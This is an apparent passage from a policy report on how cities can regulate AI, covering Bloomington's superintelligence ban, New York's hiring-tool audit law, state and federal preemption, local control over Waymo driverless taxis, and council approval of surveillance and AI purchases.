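The city could fine a company up to $2,500 a day for a proven violation or refer the case to the county prosecutor, according to WBIW's *Bloomington Common Council passes ordinance banning Artificial Superintelligence* (2026). Rollo did not claim that such a fine would matter to OpenAI. The council had little room to raise it because Indiana's Home Rule Act, which sets out what cities may do, caps fines for violating most ordinances at $2,500 for a first violation and $7,500 for later ones.

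Rollo hoped private lawsuits would add pressure. He argued that a local law could create grounds for a court order against an AI company and let individuals sue for harm. The Home Rule Act makes this doubtful, since it bars cities from writing the law that governs civil suits between private persons. A resident could perhaps still cite the ordinance in an ordinary negligence case as evidence that the company had been careless.

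He had also assured colleagues that the ordinance would cost nothing. In a memo that RedState quoted, he wrote that one section "gives the city complete enforcement discretion". That discretion protects the budget, since nobody could force the city to bring a case. It also weakens the law, because the definition is uncertain, and courts worry about that combination when they call a law vague.

Accounts differ on how the ban could be lifted. The version that Rollo introduced required 95% of eligible voters to agree to a repeal. Indiana Public Media reported on November 11 that the council had removed this requirement by amendment. Two days earlier, RedState had described it as still in force, along with a condition that scientists first agree that the technology is safe to 99.9999% certainty. Indiana Public Media's account is more likely to be right, because its reporter interviewed the sponsor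 and listed the removal as a specific amendment. Askins also reported that the council had adopted several changes before the vote. The RedState opinion piece may have relied on the earlier text.

The rule would have been vulnerable to repeal or legal challenge in any case. It amounted to a permanent ban because American elections never come near a 95% turnout, but a city council ordinarily cannot stop a later council from repealing its laws. As RedState noted, Indiana cities also need the legislature's express permission to hold an election. The ban could also expire if Indiana passed a suitable law of its own, and the council had presented it as a temporary measure for a period without state or federal rules.

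Rollo conceded much of this. He said that the ban was currently unenforceable and that enforcement had never really been the goal. He wanted hundreds of cities to pass the same law until legislators at higher levels took notice. Thomson replied that "passing a law carries responsibilities beyond stating a principle". The council had already stated the principle in June, and she had signed the statement. Still, the ordinance drew national attention, much of it mocking, before it had any legal force (Indiana Public Media, *Mayor Thomson vetoes superintelligence ordinance*, 2026).

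### A local AI law in force: New York's rule on hiring tools

New York City is a fairer test of whether a city can enforce an AI law. Its Local Law 144 of 2021 regulates the use of AI in hiring and promotion, by employers who mostly have offices in the city. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which has its own investigators, enforces it. Mayor Bill de Blasio did not sign the bill, but it became law anyway because a New York City bill does so if the mayor takes no action for 30 days. In Bloomington, the mayor's inaction would have kept it from becoming law.

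The law covers what it calls automated employment decision tools, such as software that scores applicants' résumés. Before using one, an employer must have an independent auditor check it for bias, no more than a year earlier, and must publish a summary of the results. It must also tell candidates who live in the city at least ten business days in advance. The audit centers on an impact ratio, calculated for each sex and each racial or ethnic group:

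impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool passes 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the rates are 50% and 40%, and the ratio for women is 0.8. Federal guidelines on discrimination have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a rough warning sign. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a poor ratio and keep using the tool, although it may then face a claim under ordinary discrimination law. Fines under Local Law 144 are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

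Enforcement began in July 2023, but the law's definition of a covered tool turned out to be the weak point. The law applies to a tool that "substantially" assists or replaces a person's judgment, and the department's rules defined that phrase narrowly. A tool counts if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule a human conclusion. The law does not cover employers whose recruiters treat the score as one consideration among several, and employers judge for themselves whether this applies to them.

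Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues measured the result in *Null Compliance* (2024). They had 155 students look up 391 employers as a job applicant would and record whether each had posted an audit and a notice to candidates. The students found audit reports for 18 employers (about 4.6%) and notices for 13 (about 3.3%). They may have missed some documents posted in obscure places, but a job seeker would have missed them too.

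The low figures do not prove that the other employers broke the law. An employer with no posted audit may be violating the law, may use no such tool, or may have decided that its tool does not count, and nobody outside the company can tell which. Nearly all the audits the students found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse ratios may also have decided that the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues could not separate these two explanations using public documents.

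A December 2025 audit by New York State's comptroller examined the city department's enforcement. The department had checked the websites of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied largely on complaints to find violators, but it received two between July 2023 and June 2025. One reason was that calls to the city's 311 helpline were often misdirected. When the auditors made test calls about hiring tools, 75% went to the wrong place. The auditors' cases were only potential violations, since they too worked from what companies had published, but the gap shows that the department had been missing problems visible on public websites.

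A complaint system is badly suited to this subject because few rejected applicants know that software scored them, and employers fail to post the notice meant to tell them. The city could improve matters without new technology by requiring every large employer to state each year whether it uses a covered tool, so that failing to file would itself be a violation. Bloomington could not do the same for superintelligence, because it has no list of the companies whose apps its residents might open.

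Unlike Bloomington's ordinance, Local Law 144 did lead some employers to publish bias audits that nobody had required before, and it let researchers measure how the law worked in practice.

### Where a city's powers come from

Thomson also asked what authority Bloomington had to regulate superintelligence. That depends first on the state, because states grant powers to cities in two main ways. Some follow Dillon's rule, under which a city has only the powers the state has clearly granted. Others give cities home rule, a general power to run their own affairs within limits the state sets.

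Indiana's Home Rule Act gives cities the powers they need to run their own affairs, even powers that no statute mentions, and requires courts to resolve doubts in the city's favor. Rollo argued that Bloomington could act because no state or federal law dealt with AGI, and the act gives his argument real support. But the act also lists exceptions. Besides the caps on fines and the bar on elections, it prohibits cities from regulating conduct that a state agency already regulates. If Indiana assigned a state agency to supervise AI developers, Bloomington could lose its authority even if the new law didn't mention cities.

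Preemption is the general name for the ways in which higher law cancels or bars local law. Lawyers distinguish three:

- Express preemption: the higher law contains a clause that cancels lower governments' rules on a subject.
- Implied preemption: there is no such clause, but the higher government regulates the subject so thoroughly that a court concludes it left no room for others.
- Conflict preemption: a person cannot obey both laws, or the local law defeats the purpose of the higher one. Courts often treat this as a variety of implied preemption.

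A higher law can also set a floor, which lets lower governments be stricter, or a ceiling, which does not. The federal minimum wage is a floor, so federal law allows any state or city to require more. Indiana, however, bars its cities, including Bloomington, from setting a higher minimum. A city can therefore adopt a stricter rule only if no government above it forbids this.

Indiana has repeatedly restricted what Bloomington can do. Bloom Magazine's *How State Government Restricts What City of Bloomington Can Do* lists wages, affordable-housing rules and a local income tax for buses among the areas where the state has blocked city action. In 2016 a state bill stopped the city's plan to ban plastic bags. Legislators also added a late section to a state budget that voided the city's plan to annex neighboring land, but the Indiana Supreme Court later struck that section down because it singled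 out one city. A statute that barred all Indiana cities from regulating AI would not have this defect.

Some states go beyond overriding local laws and punish the cities that pass them. This practice, named after the law journal article *Hyper Preemption* (2018), is intended to discourage local lawmaking in general. Under a 2016 Arizona law, any state legislator can ask the attorney general to investigate a local ordinance, and a city that keeps an unlawful one can lose its share of state revenue. A council subject to such a law would have to weigh a symbolic AI ban against the possible loss of money for police and roads.

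The federal Constitution also limits local laws, even where Congress has passed nothing. Courts may strike down a local law that discriminates against companies from other states or places a heavy burden on interstate trade. Bloomington's ban treated local and outside companies alike, which makes it easier to defend. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law against selling pork from closely confined pigs, though nearly all the pork came from other states. A ban on selling a product in one place can be lawful even when the producers are elsewhere. Courts have not settled how far this extends to an online service, or whether the output of an AI system counts as protected speech.

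### Whether the ban could stand in California

California has the clearest American example of express preemption aimed at local AI rules. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) cancels any rule that a city, county or local agency adopted on or after January 1, 2025, "specifically related to the regulation of frontier developers" in their management of catastrophic risk. The governor signed the bill in September 2025, so the clause also covers such rules adopted in the nearly nine months before, including while the legislature was still debating the bill.

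Under the act, a frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that such a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The act lists the kinds of incident that count, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or evading the control of its developer or user.

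Suppose that a California city copied Bloomington's ordinance word for word in November 2026. The date falls inside the clause. The sponsor's stated reason, an existential risk from AI that escapes human control, falls inside the definition of catastrophic risk. What remains is whether the ordinance regulates frontier developers "specifically", and the answer depends on whom the city tries to enforce it against:

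| Target of the ban | The city's best argument | Likely result in California |
|---|---|---|
| The developer that offers the system to residents | The ban applies to any person or corporation, and forbids a product without telling a developer how to manage risk | Cancelled, since hardly anyone but a frontier developer could build such a system |
| A local business that deploys the system | The business has never trained a model, so it is not a frontier developer | Uncertain; the express clause may not reach it, but a court could still find a conflict with the state's scheme |
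| The city's own offices | A city choosing its own software regulates nobody | Stands |

The city's argument in the first row has some force, because the legislature wrote "specifically related" when it could have written "related". But refusing a product because it might escape control is a decision about catastrophic risk, and a court would probably see a complete ban as the strictest way to regulate that risk. The city could also argue that a system trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations is not a frontier model. This would help only against a company that had never trained a frontier model, because the clause protects developers, not particular models.

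A city might also give different reasons for its law. Rollo worried about jobs as well as extinction, and a local rule about layoffs or privacy is not a rule on catastrophic risk. The terms of such a rule would have to really fit its purpose. A ban on all superintelligence "for any purpose" would look like the old ordinance with only the stated reasons changed.

The clause clearly would not override Local Law 144, because that law regulates employers and deals with discrimination. California's legislature took away cities' power to regulate the subject they know least about and are least able to enforce rules on, but left them most decisions about use. Cities therefore have no say on that subject even if the state enforces SB 53 poorly. Only the state attorney general can bring a case under the act, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

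### The federal position

Congress could cancel all these laws at once. In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have stopped states and their political subdivisions, including cities and counties, from regulating AI for ten years. In *Proposed 10-year ban on state AI laws would repeat social media mistakes*, Anzalone (2025) reports that Mark Bartholomew, a law professor at the University at Buffalo, objected that the country had already seen with social media what regulatory hesitation leads to. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision. If it had become law, New York could not have enforced its hiring law, and a ban like Bloomington's would have been unenforceable until 2035, however it was worded.

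President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 in December 2025, creating a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered most burdensome, and threatened to withhold some of the federal money that states receive for broadband. An executive order cannot cancel a state or local law by itself. Congress must pass a law that overrides it, or a judge must find that it conflicts with an act of Congress or the Constitution. In practice, the order makes such laws riskier to pass, particularly for a small city that would have to pay for its own legal defense.

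The order also asked the president's advisers to draft a national law that would override state AI laws but exempt some subjects, including child safety, data center infrastructure apart from general permitting reforms, and state governments' purchase and use of AI. Local bodies have the most control over buying AI and siting data centers, and even a White House opposed to state regulation of AI did not ask to take over these decisions. The exemptions are only instructions for drafting a proposal, and Congress could ignore them.

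As changed in November 2026, the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would set a floor, so states could keep or pass stricter rules. Cities would gain less. California's SB 53 would still cancel local rules on catastrophic risk, because a federal floor does not restore powers that a state has withheld. In Indiana, Bloomington could still act until the legislature objected. A floor that expressly protected cities from their own states would go further, but it would be unusual, because Congress normally leaves a state's relations with its cities to the state.

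### What the European Union leaves to its members

Under the EU's AI Act, a member state may not restrict the development, sale or use of AI systems on grounds that the act already covers, unless the act allows it. The act is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state, and one of its purposes is to let AI systems move freely across borders.

The exceptions mostly concern how AI is used. Member states may pass laws that give workers more protection when employers use AI, and stricter laws on remote biometric identification, such as police facial recognition in public places. Each country must set up at least one regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting for testing new systems, and regions and cities may add their own. National authorities can also act against a system that presents a risk, but they must notify the Commission and the other member states, which can object. Only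 the Commission supervises general-purpose AI models.

Laws other than the AI Act still apply to AI systems. In March 2023, before the AI Act became law, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company withdrew ChatGPT from the country. The service returned about four weeks later with clearer privacy information, a way to object to the use of personal data in training and a check on users' ages. Although Italy had nearly 60 million people, a specialist regulator and a European law that allowed large fines, the changes concerned only data and access, and OpenAI continued to decide which models to release.

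A European city has none of these powers. It can refuse to buy a system, set conditions on a purchase, and run a sandbox. To get a ban like Bloomington's, it would have to persuade its national government or the Commission that the system was dangerous.

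## Local say over driverless cars

States license most driverless cars, and a city can usually do little more than comment. This is so even though a driverless taxi should be easier for a city to govern than a chatbot, because it uses streets that the city maintains and polices. The largest operator, Waymo, is a sister company of Google and runs taxis in 15 American cities.

### California's two permits

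A company needs two permits to run a driverless taxi service in California. The first comes from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which decides whether the cars may drive on public roads. The company's application specifies the area and conditions it designed the cars for, known as the operational design domain, and the DMV grants the permit if it is satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk. The company must apply again before it enlarges the area.

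The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates chartered passenger cars, then decides whether the company may charge for rides. It requires a passenger safety plan that covers, for example, how a rider can reach the company during a trip and what happens if someone hostile approaches the car. The commissioners vote on a company's first driverless service. For later expansions, the company files a revised plan, which commission staff can approve if it follows the existing rules.

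A city or anyone else may protest at this second stage, within 20 days of a filing. The six permitted grounds include faulty notice, a breach of the law and material errors in the company's data. A protest may not object to a policy the commission has already settled, according to the CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

The commission settled its policy on local control in 2020, when it rejected cities' request for a rule requiring local approval of driverless cars in their areas. It feared a patchwork of conflicting local rules, Streetsblog California (2020) reported.

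San Francisco fought the policy at every later stage. In August 2023 the commission voted 3–1 to let Waymo and Cruise, then its main rival, charge for driverless rides in the city at any hour. The companies could already give those rides for free, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023), so the vote decided only whether they could charge. The city asked the commission to suspend the decision. It also complained, in a request for a rehearing, that Waymo did not have to report the many times its cars had obstructed streets, according to a filing published by the city's transport agency, SFMTA.

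The city then sued and lost. In January 2025 an appeals court found that the commission had followed its own rules and acted within its authority, according to Perkins Coie's *CPUC Did Not Abuse its Discretion*. The city, which had asked for better data about self-driving cars, also failed to persuade the judges that they crash more often than human drivers. It had extrapolated its figure from a limited set of data, according to Bloomberg Law's *Waymo’s San Francisco Robotaxi Expansion Gets Court’s Safety Nod* (2025).

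### San Diego's protest

On January 28, 2026, Waymo asked the CPUC to approve an expansion that included San Diego and Sacramento. The commission's staff received 29 responses in support and two protests, from the San Diego Metropolitan Transit System and its taxicab committee. The transit system warned that stalled cars could block its buses and trolley tracks, as they had blocked streets in San Francisco during a power cut in December 2025. It also argued that Waymo would harm the taxi trade, and that cities and counties should have a say in whether the service operated there.

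The staff ruled that none of this was a proper ground for protest. Road safety was a matter for the DMV, which had approved the new area two months before the transit system could protest to the CPUC. Taxi competition and local control belonged in a general proceeding on driverless car policy. But when the CPUC (2025) announced that proceeding, it highlighted subjects such as airport service and unaccompanied minors, and not local control. A draft of the first ruling, the CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), dealt mainly with exemptions, suspended permits and airports.

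In its reply to the protests, Waymo (2026) pointed out that no other local agency in the new territory, which included Oakland, Berkeley and Long Beach, had objected. Those agencies may have welcomed the cars, or their lawyers may have concluded that their objections fell outside the permitted grounds for protest.

A union of ride-hailing drivers had more success than the transit system. In May, after the union made a formal complaint, the staff asked Waymo how it kept unaccompanied minors out of its cars, according to Infobae's *El vacío regulatorio que te permite viajar gratis en Waymo* (2026). They also asked how it protected riders during large disruptions, referring to the San Francisco power cut, which had stranded more than 60 Waymo cars in traffic. The review grew longer, and in the meantime Waymo could not charge for rides in its new model, the Ojai. The union may have cared more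 about its members' work than about minors, but it had raised a question of passenger safety, which the commission regulates, while the transit system had asked for a vote on the service itself.

The staff approved the expansion on August 14. It covers 18 counties and lets Waymo more than triple its service area around Los Angeles and San Francisco, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo wins approval for drastic expansion in Los Angeles, Bay Area regions* (2026).

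### Colorado's 2017 law

In Colorado, cities cannot even file a protest against driverless cars. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 17-213* (2017) lets anyone use an automated driving system that can comply with every state and federal driving law. It expressly bars state agencies and local governments from setting standards for such a system that are "different from the standards set for a human driver". The legislature reasoned that elderly and disabled people need to travel across several jurisdictions. It also hoped to cut traffic deaths by up to 90%; more than 600 people had died on the state's roads in 2016. It recognised that the cars would affect transit workers and encouraged the state to study those effects.

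The clause restricts the state as well as the city. City officials told a Denver council committee in November 2026 that Waymo's permit comes from the Colorado Public Utilities Commission, which had no application form for driverless cars and so classified them as "luxury limousines". Waymo checked a box to certify that its technology was safe, and no public official assessed the claim, according to Denver7, a local television station. Only a system that cannot obey existing traffic law needs approval from the Colorado Department of Transportation (CDOT) and the state patrol, according to CDOT's *Autonomous Vehicles*.

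Waymo had opened to the public in Denver in September, with 60 cars covering 50 square miles. The committee chair complained that the company "just kind of appeared". Officials told the committee that Denver could not issue permits, revoke the state's permit or require Waymo to share data. The clause's wording might be narrower than that. It forbids special standards for automated driving, and a city could argue that a duty to share data is not a driving standard, though Denver's officials do not read it that way.

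The police had responded to four crashes involving Waymo cars. All were minor, nobody was injured, and Waymo was not at fault in any. In three of them, another driver hit the Waymo and left the scene. But one Waymo drove into a farmers' market because it mistook a road closure sign that someone had moved for the edge of the road. Others drove into paving work, including wet asphalt. Waymo has since changed how it times road closures. Denver officials expect the legislature to revisit the law and plan to work with the state when the session opens in January 2027.

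Large majorities in both chambers of Colorado's legislature backed a bill to keep automated driving out of the heaviest commercial trucks, according to The Sum & Substance's *As autonomous vehicles proliferate, Colorado officials debate the need for more regulation*. The bill did not become law.

### The levers that cities still have

Cities without power over the permit have used airport access, traffic enforcement, emergency procedures, requests for data and appeals to higher governments.

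Control of an airport is the strongest of these local powers because the airport acts as a landowner. On December 3, 2026, the CPUC voted 5–0 to allow driverless taxis at airports under all of its programs if the airport consents, according to Teslarati's *Tesla, Zoox, Waymo get clear path for robotaxi airport pickups in California* (2026). San Francisco's airport had already used this power to control the timing and location of service. It began a pilot in September 2025, admitted passengers from January 29, 2026, and put the pickup point at the rental car center, a train ride from the terminals, according to Passenger Terminal Today's *Autonomous taxi service approved to begin passenger operations at San Francisco Airport*. Denver's airport has let Waymo map its roads but not carry passengers there. San Diego's council lacks this power because a separate regional authority runs the airport,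 so the council could only ask that authority for a ban.

Police in San Bruno, California, stopped a driverless car after an illegal U-turn but could not issue a citation because state law required a person to receive it, according to Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules*. The California DMV changed this in rules it adopted on April 28, 2026 (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Since July 1, an officer can issue a notice of noncompliance to the company, which must respond within 72 hours, according to Inside Global Tech. Denver's police will be able to mail citations to the owner of a car that a camera has identified.

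Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of driverless cars, doubted that a fine of several hundred dollars would mean much to a big company. He told ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* that keeping count of citations might still motivate the company, and that the important thing was what happened afterwards. California's new rules also let the DMV place targeted restrictions on a company's operations, so a city's notices could become evidence for doing so.

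The same rules give local officials one direct power over a fleet, which is to order companies to clear an area in an emergency. Companies must then direct their cars to leave within two minutes. They must also answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and update their emergency plans every year. These rules address a common complaint that driverless cars get in the way of emergency crews. On July 8, 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety agency, wrote to driverless car companies about vehicles that had driven into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to recognise flares and flashing lights, according to News Anyway.

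Requests for data have achieved less. Denver can request data but cannot require it, so its police are building their own record with a tool that lets officers log incidents that are not crimes or crashes, such as the one at the farmers' market. In California, Waymo, Tesla, Zoox and Lyft opposed new reports on airport trips. The CPUC added none, though it did expand public disclosure of where the cars operate.

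San Diego's city council unanimously passed a nonbinding resolution on September 14, 2026, the month Waymo launched there. It urged the state to let cities decide whether and how driverless cars operate, according to Voice of San Diego's *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo* (2026). It also asked driverless car companies to avoid bike lanes and pedestrian paths, and supported a federal bill on emergency response, according to KPBS's *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*. Waymo's representative called the resolution premature and said the company had trained nearly 300 of the city's first responders.

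San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, made a more specific request. He had championed Waymo's growth. Then, on July 4, 2026, its cars became stuck in the traffic around a fireworks display that drew more than 100,000 people, and they trapped shuttle buses that were carrying people home. Lurie asked the state's transportation secretary to make companies pass four tests before they deploy cars at scale:

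- They can quickly clear disabled cars from traffic lanes.
- They can reroute cars during an emergency.
- They share live operating data with local agencies.
- They have shown in testing that their systems withstand a surge in traffic and demand.

Lurie has little legal authority to set these standards, even in San Francisco. But a state agency could adopt his tests almost as written, since each describes something a company can demonstrate. San Diego's resolution asks for a transfer of power, which the CPUC has refused since 2020.

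### Minneapolis and Washington claim more

Minnesota has no state law on driverless taxis. A bill failed in the legislature in the spring of 2026, and it is unclear whether cities have the authority to regulate them instead, according to MPR News' *Waymo robotaxi regulation up for Minneapolis City Council vote* (2026). The Minneapolis council nevertheless voted 7–6 on October 1 to require a city license for driverless taxis and a human monitor in each one. Monitors would have needed a driver's license and immediate access to the steering and brakes, and companies would have had to pay them at least the minimum wage. The rule would have taken effect in October 2027. At the time of the vote, Waymo was still testing in the city with people behind the wheel.

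Supporters of the ordinance wanted to protect more than 10,000 local drivers for services such as Uber and Lyft, according to Fox 9's *Waymo in Minneapolis*. Waymo called it a de facto ban, and Mayor Jacob Frey agreed and vetoed it the next day. He wrote in his veto letter that cities should have a role, but that the ordinance ignored curb management, emergency response and traffic enforcement, according to Fox 9's *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto* (2026). His spokesperson called the ordinance "a bait for the state to come in and pre-empt us". On October 15 the council voted 7–5 to override the veto, two votes short of the required nine, according to CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*.

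Frey's fear of the state was reasonable, because requiring a monitor in every car defeats most of the purpose of a driverless taxi and would have given the company a strong reason to seek a state law like Colorado's. Neighboring St. Paul was more cautious. On October 14 its council ordered a study of the effects on transit, drivers, disabled people and emergency services before it writes any rules, according to Fox 9's *St. Paul council authorizes driverless vehicle study, Minneapolis tries to override veto*.

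Washington, D.C., is not part of any state, so its council makes the rules that a state legislature would make elsewhere, though Congress can overrule it. District law allows driverless cars only for testing, with a person at the wheel. Unlike in Denver, where the cars could start unless the state stopped them, the council can block their launch by leaving the law unchanged.

Charles Allen, who chairs the council's transportation committee, proposed lifting the ban with conditions. His first bill would have limited each company to 200 cars until 2028, taxed them 15 cents a mile and paid to train taxi and rideshare drivers. It also included a $1 million application fee and a $5 million permit fee, according to Mondaq's *Hearing On D.C. Autonomous Vehicle Bill Highlights Benefits And Concerns* (2026). Allen argued that the District had let Uber and Lyft in without rules and should not repeat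 the mistake, according to Fox 5 DC's *Updated DC bill aims to regulate autonomous vehicles by 2028*. A revised bill capped the total at 800 cars and gave rideshare drivers the right to organise.

A bill to bring autonomous vehicles to Washington, D.C., failed in committee in November 2026 on a 3–3 vote, Ibrahim reported in *D.C. Rejects Robotaxis To Protect Jobs*. Mayor-elect Janeese Lewis George, who voted no, said the District could not be "a guinea pig", according to Fox 5 DC's *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*. Opponents said they wanted the cars eventually, after more work on workers' rights and on the District's motorcades and protests.

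### What a veto costs and what residents catch

The main argument against a local veto is that driverless cars crash less often than human drivers. Waymo's own analysis, which Fortune reported in November, found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Waymo has an interest in that figure, but research published in July by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile.

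By a rough calculation, Washington's refusal could mean about 18 more injury crashes a year. This assumes a fleet of 800 cars, each driving 150 miles a day, or about 44 million miles a year in total. American police record roughly one injury crash for every two million miles, so human drivers would have about 22 over that distance, and cars with Waymo's crash rate would have about 18 fewer. The number prevented could be several times higher, because city streets see more crashes per mile than highways, or lower if the cars mostly replaced train trips or drove around empty. For Denver's 60 cars, the same calculation gives one or two a year. A veto over a small pilot therefore forgoes little safety benefit, but the loss grows as the fleet does.

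Some people would lose more than most without driverless cars. Jessie Wolinsky, a legally blind San Franciscan, has taken 644 Waymo rides and values being alone in the car after unsettling experiences with male drivers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘I feel safer around a Waymo.’* In Minneapolis, disabled residents testified that ordinary ride-hailing drivers had cancelled on them because of a service animal or a wheelchair, according to CBS News' *Minneapolis Mayor Jacob Frey vetoes driverless rideshare ordinance*. The benefit is limited for wheelchair users in Colorado, where no state law requires companies to provide cars that take wheelchairs.

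Crash statistics leave out much of what cities complain about, such as driverless taxis that stop in front of ambulances, trap buses or enter farmers' markets. The cars can therefore injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers and still fail in ways that matter to a fire chief. Human drivers also block ambulances, but nobody has published a count of blocked emergencies per mile that would allow a comparison. Cities noticed these failures first because their own staff had to deal with them. The San Diego transit system warned the CPUC about its trolley tracks in February. In November, after an incident at one of the city's trolley stations, local transportation officials renewed their call for more control, according to *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (Murga, 2026).

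That month the DMV, which had the necessary power, barred Waymo from California's freeways after three of its cars entered an active construction zone and another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic, according to NBC Palm Springs' *California Bans Waymo Self-Driving Cars From State Freeways Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Waymo then restricted freeway driving in its other markets too, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026). One state agency's decision thus affected service in many states, probably because Waymo expected the same fault wherever it used the same driving software. The cars still run on city streets, so the ban affected riders far less than a full withdrawal would have.

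Most of the faults that cities caught concern particular streets and hours. A state could deal with them by letting cities set road closures, pickup zones and emergency routes that companies must follow, which would keep nearly all the safety gain. The drivers' objection is harder to address because rules about streets would not replace their income. Crystal Middleton, a security officer, told the D.C. Council that she drives for Uber and Lyft for five or six hours after a nine-hour shift to pay for groceries and her phone, according to WTOP News' *‘Job killer’, independence creator* (2026). Waymo said that clear rules would increase its local workforce from dozens to hundreds, but the district has about 35,000 gig workers. The offer of bargaining rights did not win the fourth vote.

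## Local approval of AI bought by public bodies

A city that cannot license driverless taxis can still decide what its own departments buy. In October 2026 Pflugerville, Texas, a suburb of Austin, passed a law setting out how it makes those decisions, after a dispute over its police cameras.

Police in Pflugerville, Texas, had used license plate readers from the company Flock Safety since 2020. The cameras photograph passing cars, and software reads the plates into a database that other police departments can search if the city lets them. Pflugerville gave access only to approved partners. A resident obtained the search records through a public information request. According to council member Jonathan Coffman, 459 outside organisations had made nearly 1.6 million searches that included the city's cameras in six months, or about 8,700 a day. Flock's website listed 78 organisations with access.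 Coffman said staff had checked the city's settings and found that the settings should have blocked this sharing, FOX 7 Austin's *Flock cameras in Texas* reported. The council voted unanimously to end the 28-camera contract.

Most of the evidence on how local approval works comes from license plate readers, because cities have publicly debated hundreds of these cameras. Plate readers are a far simpler kind of AI than general-purpose models.

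### The steps of an approval ordinance

An approval ordinance is a local law that requires departments to get the council's consent before buying or using certain technology. American cities developed these laws for police surveillance, and some are now extending them to AI. Pflugerville's council unanimously passed one such law, the SAFE Act (secure, accountable, fair and explainable), according to FOX 7 Austin's *Pflugerville City Council passes SAFE Act to regulate AI, surveillance*.

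Neighboring Austin acted after residents protested a plan to put security cameras in its parks under a contract worth up to $2 million. The City of Austin's *Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology (TRUST) Act* (2026), a resolution of February 5, set out what an ordinance had to contain. The council passed that ordinance 10–0 on April 23, with one member absent, according to Y'ALL, City Hall's *Item 29* (2026). Boston 25 News (2026) reported that the council in Quincy, Massachusetts, approved a shorter ordinance on November 9 and overrode Mayor Tom Koch's veto on November 30, which took six votes.

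An ordinance must specify which purchases need review. Austin's resolution covers "surveillance technology", meaning devices and software that monitor people and collect information someone could link to them. A department needs a vote to acquire a new tool, use an old one in a new way, share a tool or its data with an outside body, or accept a grant or donation for one outside the annual budget. Rules written for spending can miss donated tools. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Palantir, a data analysis company that donated predictive policing software to New Orleans. Low-priced tools can also escape review. Palo Alto, California, closed that gap early with its *Surveillance and Privacy Protection Ordinance* (2018), which requires council approval of contracts for new surveillance technology "of any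 type and any amount".

Austin's resolution exempts standard business software and gives word processors as the example, so an AI assistant that summarises residents' letters would probably never come before the council. Pflugerville's act deals with AI more directly. It allows staff to use AI as an aid but not as a replacement for human judgment in significant decisions, such as those on permits, code enforcement or access to city services.

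The next step is an impact report. In Austin, the city manager's staff write a privacy impact assessment with the chief information security officer and the city attorney. The resolution lists ten factors that weigh strongly against a finding of low risk, including collecting data on people not suspected of a crime, letting a third party train AI on the data, and frequent violations by other users of the same technology. Staff must also draft a use policy that lists every authorised use, specifies who can see the data and for how long, and describes the tool's AI features.

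The resolution required staff to publish these papers two weeks before the vote. Council member Marc Duchen said he and some colleagues had about three days to understand the 17-page resolution itself, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin City Council passes TRUST Act* (2026). Bradshaw explains in *What To Know About Austin's TRUST Act* that the final ordinance gives the public four weeks.

Under the resolution, a department does not need the council's approval if the assessment finds "no or minimal risk". The people who make that finding work for the same city manager as the department that wants the tool. The resolution also ties publication of the assessment to a council meeting, and a tool rated as minimal risk would have no meeting. Emergencies are a second exception, with tighter limits. The department must stop using the tool when the emergency ends, the city manager must normally report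 to the council within 120 days, and general crime reduction does not count as an emergency.

Cities involve residents at different points. Pflugerville's council appoints a resident commission to review proposed technology and advise staff and the council. Austin's volunteer Technology Commission asked for a role in sensitive contracts in its *Recommendation for Establishing Community Input and Technology Commission Review* (2025), but the approval steps in the resolution still run from staff straight to the council. According to the City of San Diego, its staff must hold a community meeting in each council district where they propose to use a technology. Quincy requires a public hearing before the city signs with a new surveillance company. "We don't want the mayor to adopt these new cameras overnight," a resident, Ethan King, told Boston 25 News. None of these bodies or meetings can stop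 a purchase, though their advice would carry more weight if the council had to answer it in public.

In Pflugerville, Texas, the city may not use facial recognition, tracking of lawful political activity or systems that score people on their behavior unless the council authorises it. The council must also approve any outside body's continuing access to city data, with limited exceptions for emergencies. Other Texas cities leave much more to staff. Under the City of Arlington's *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, the city manager approves AI that the city classes as needing heightened scrutiny. Community Impact (2025) reported that Buda adopted a single policy in August 2025 with a list of approved platforms, including ChatGPT, Copilot, Grok and Flock's cameras. A list is quick to use, but ChatGPT carries quite different risks when it drafts a newsletter than when it helps to decide a permit.

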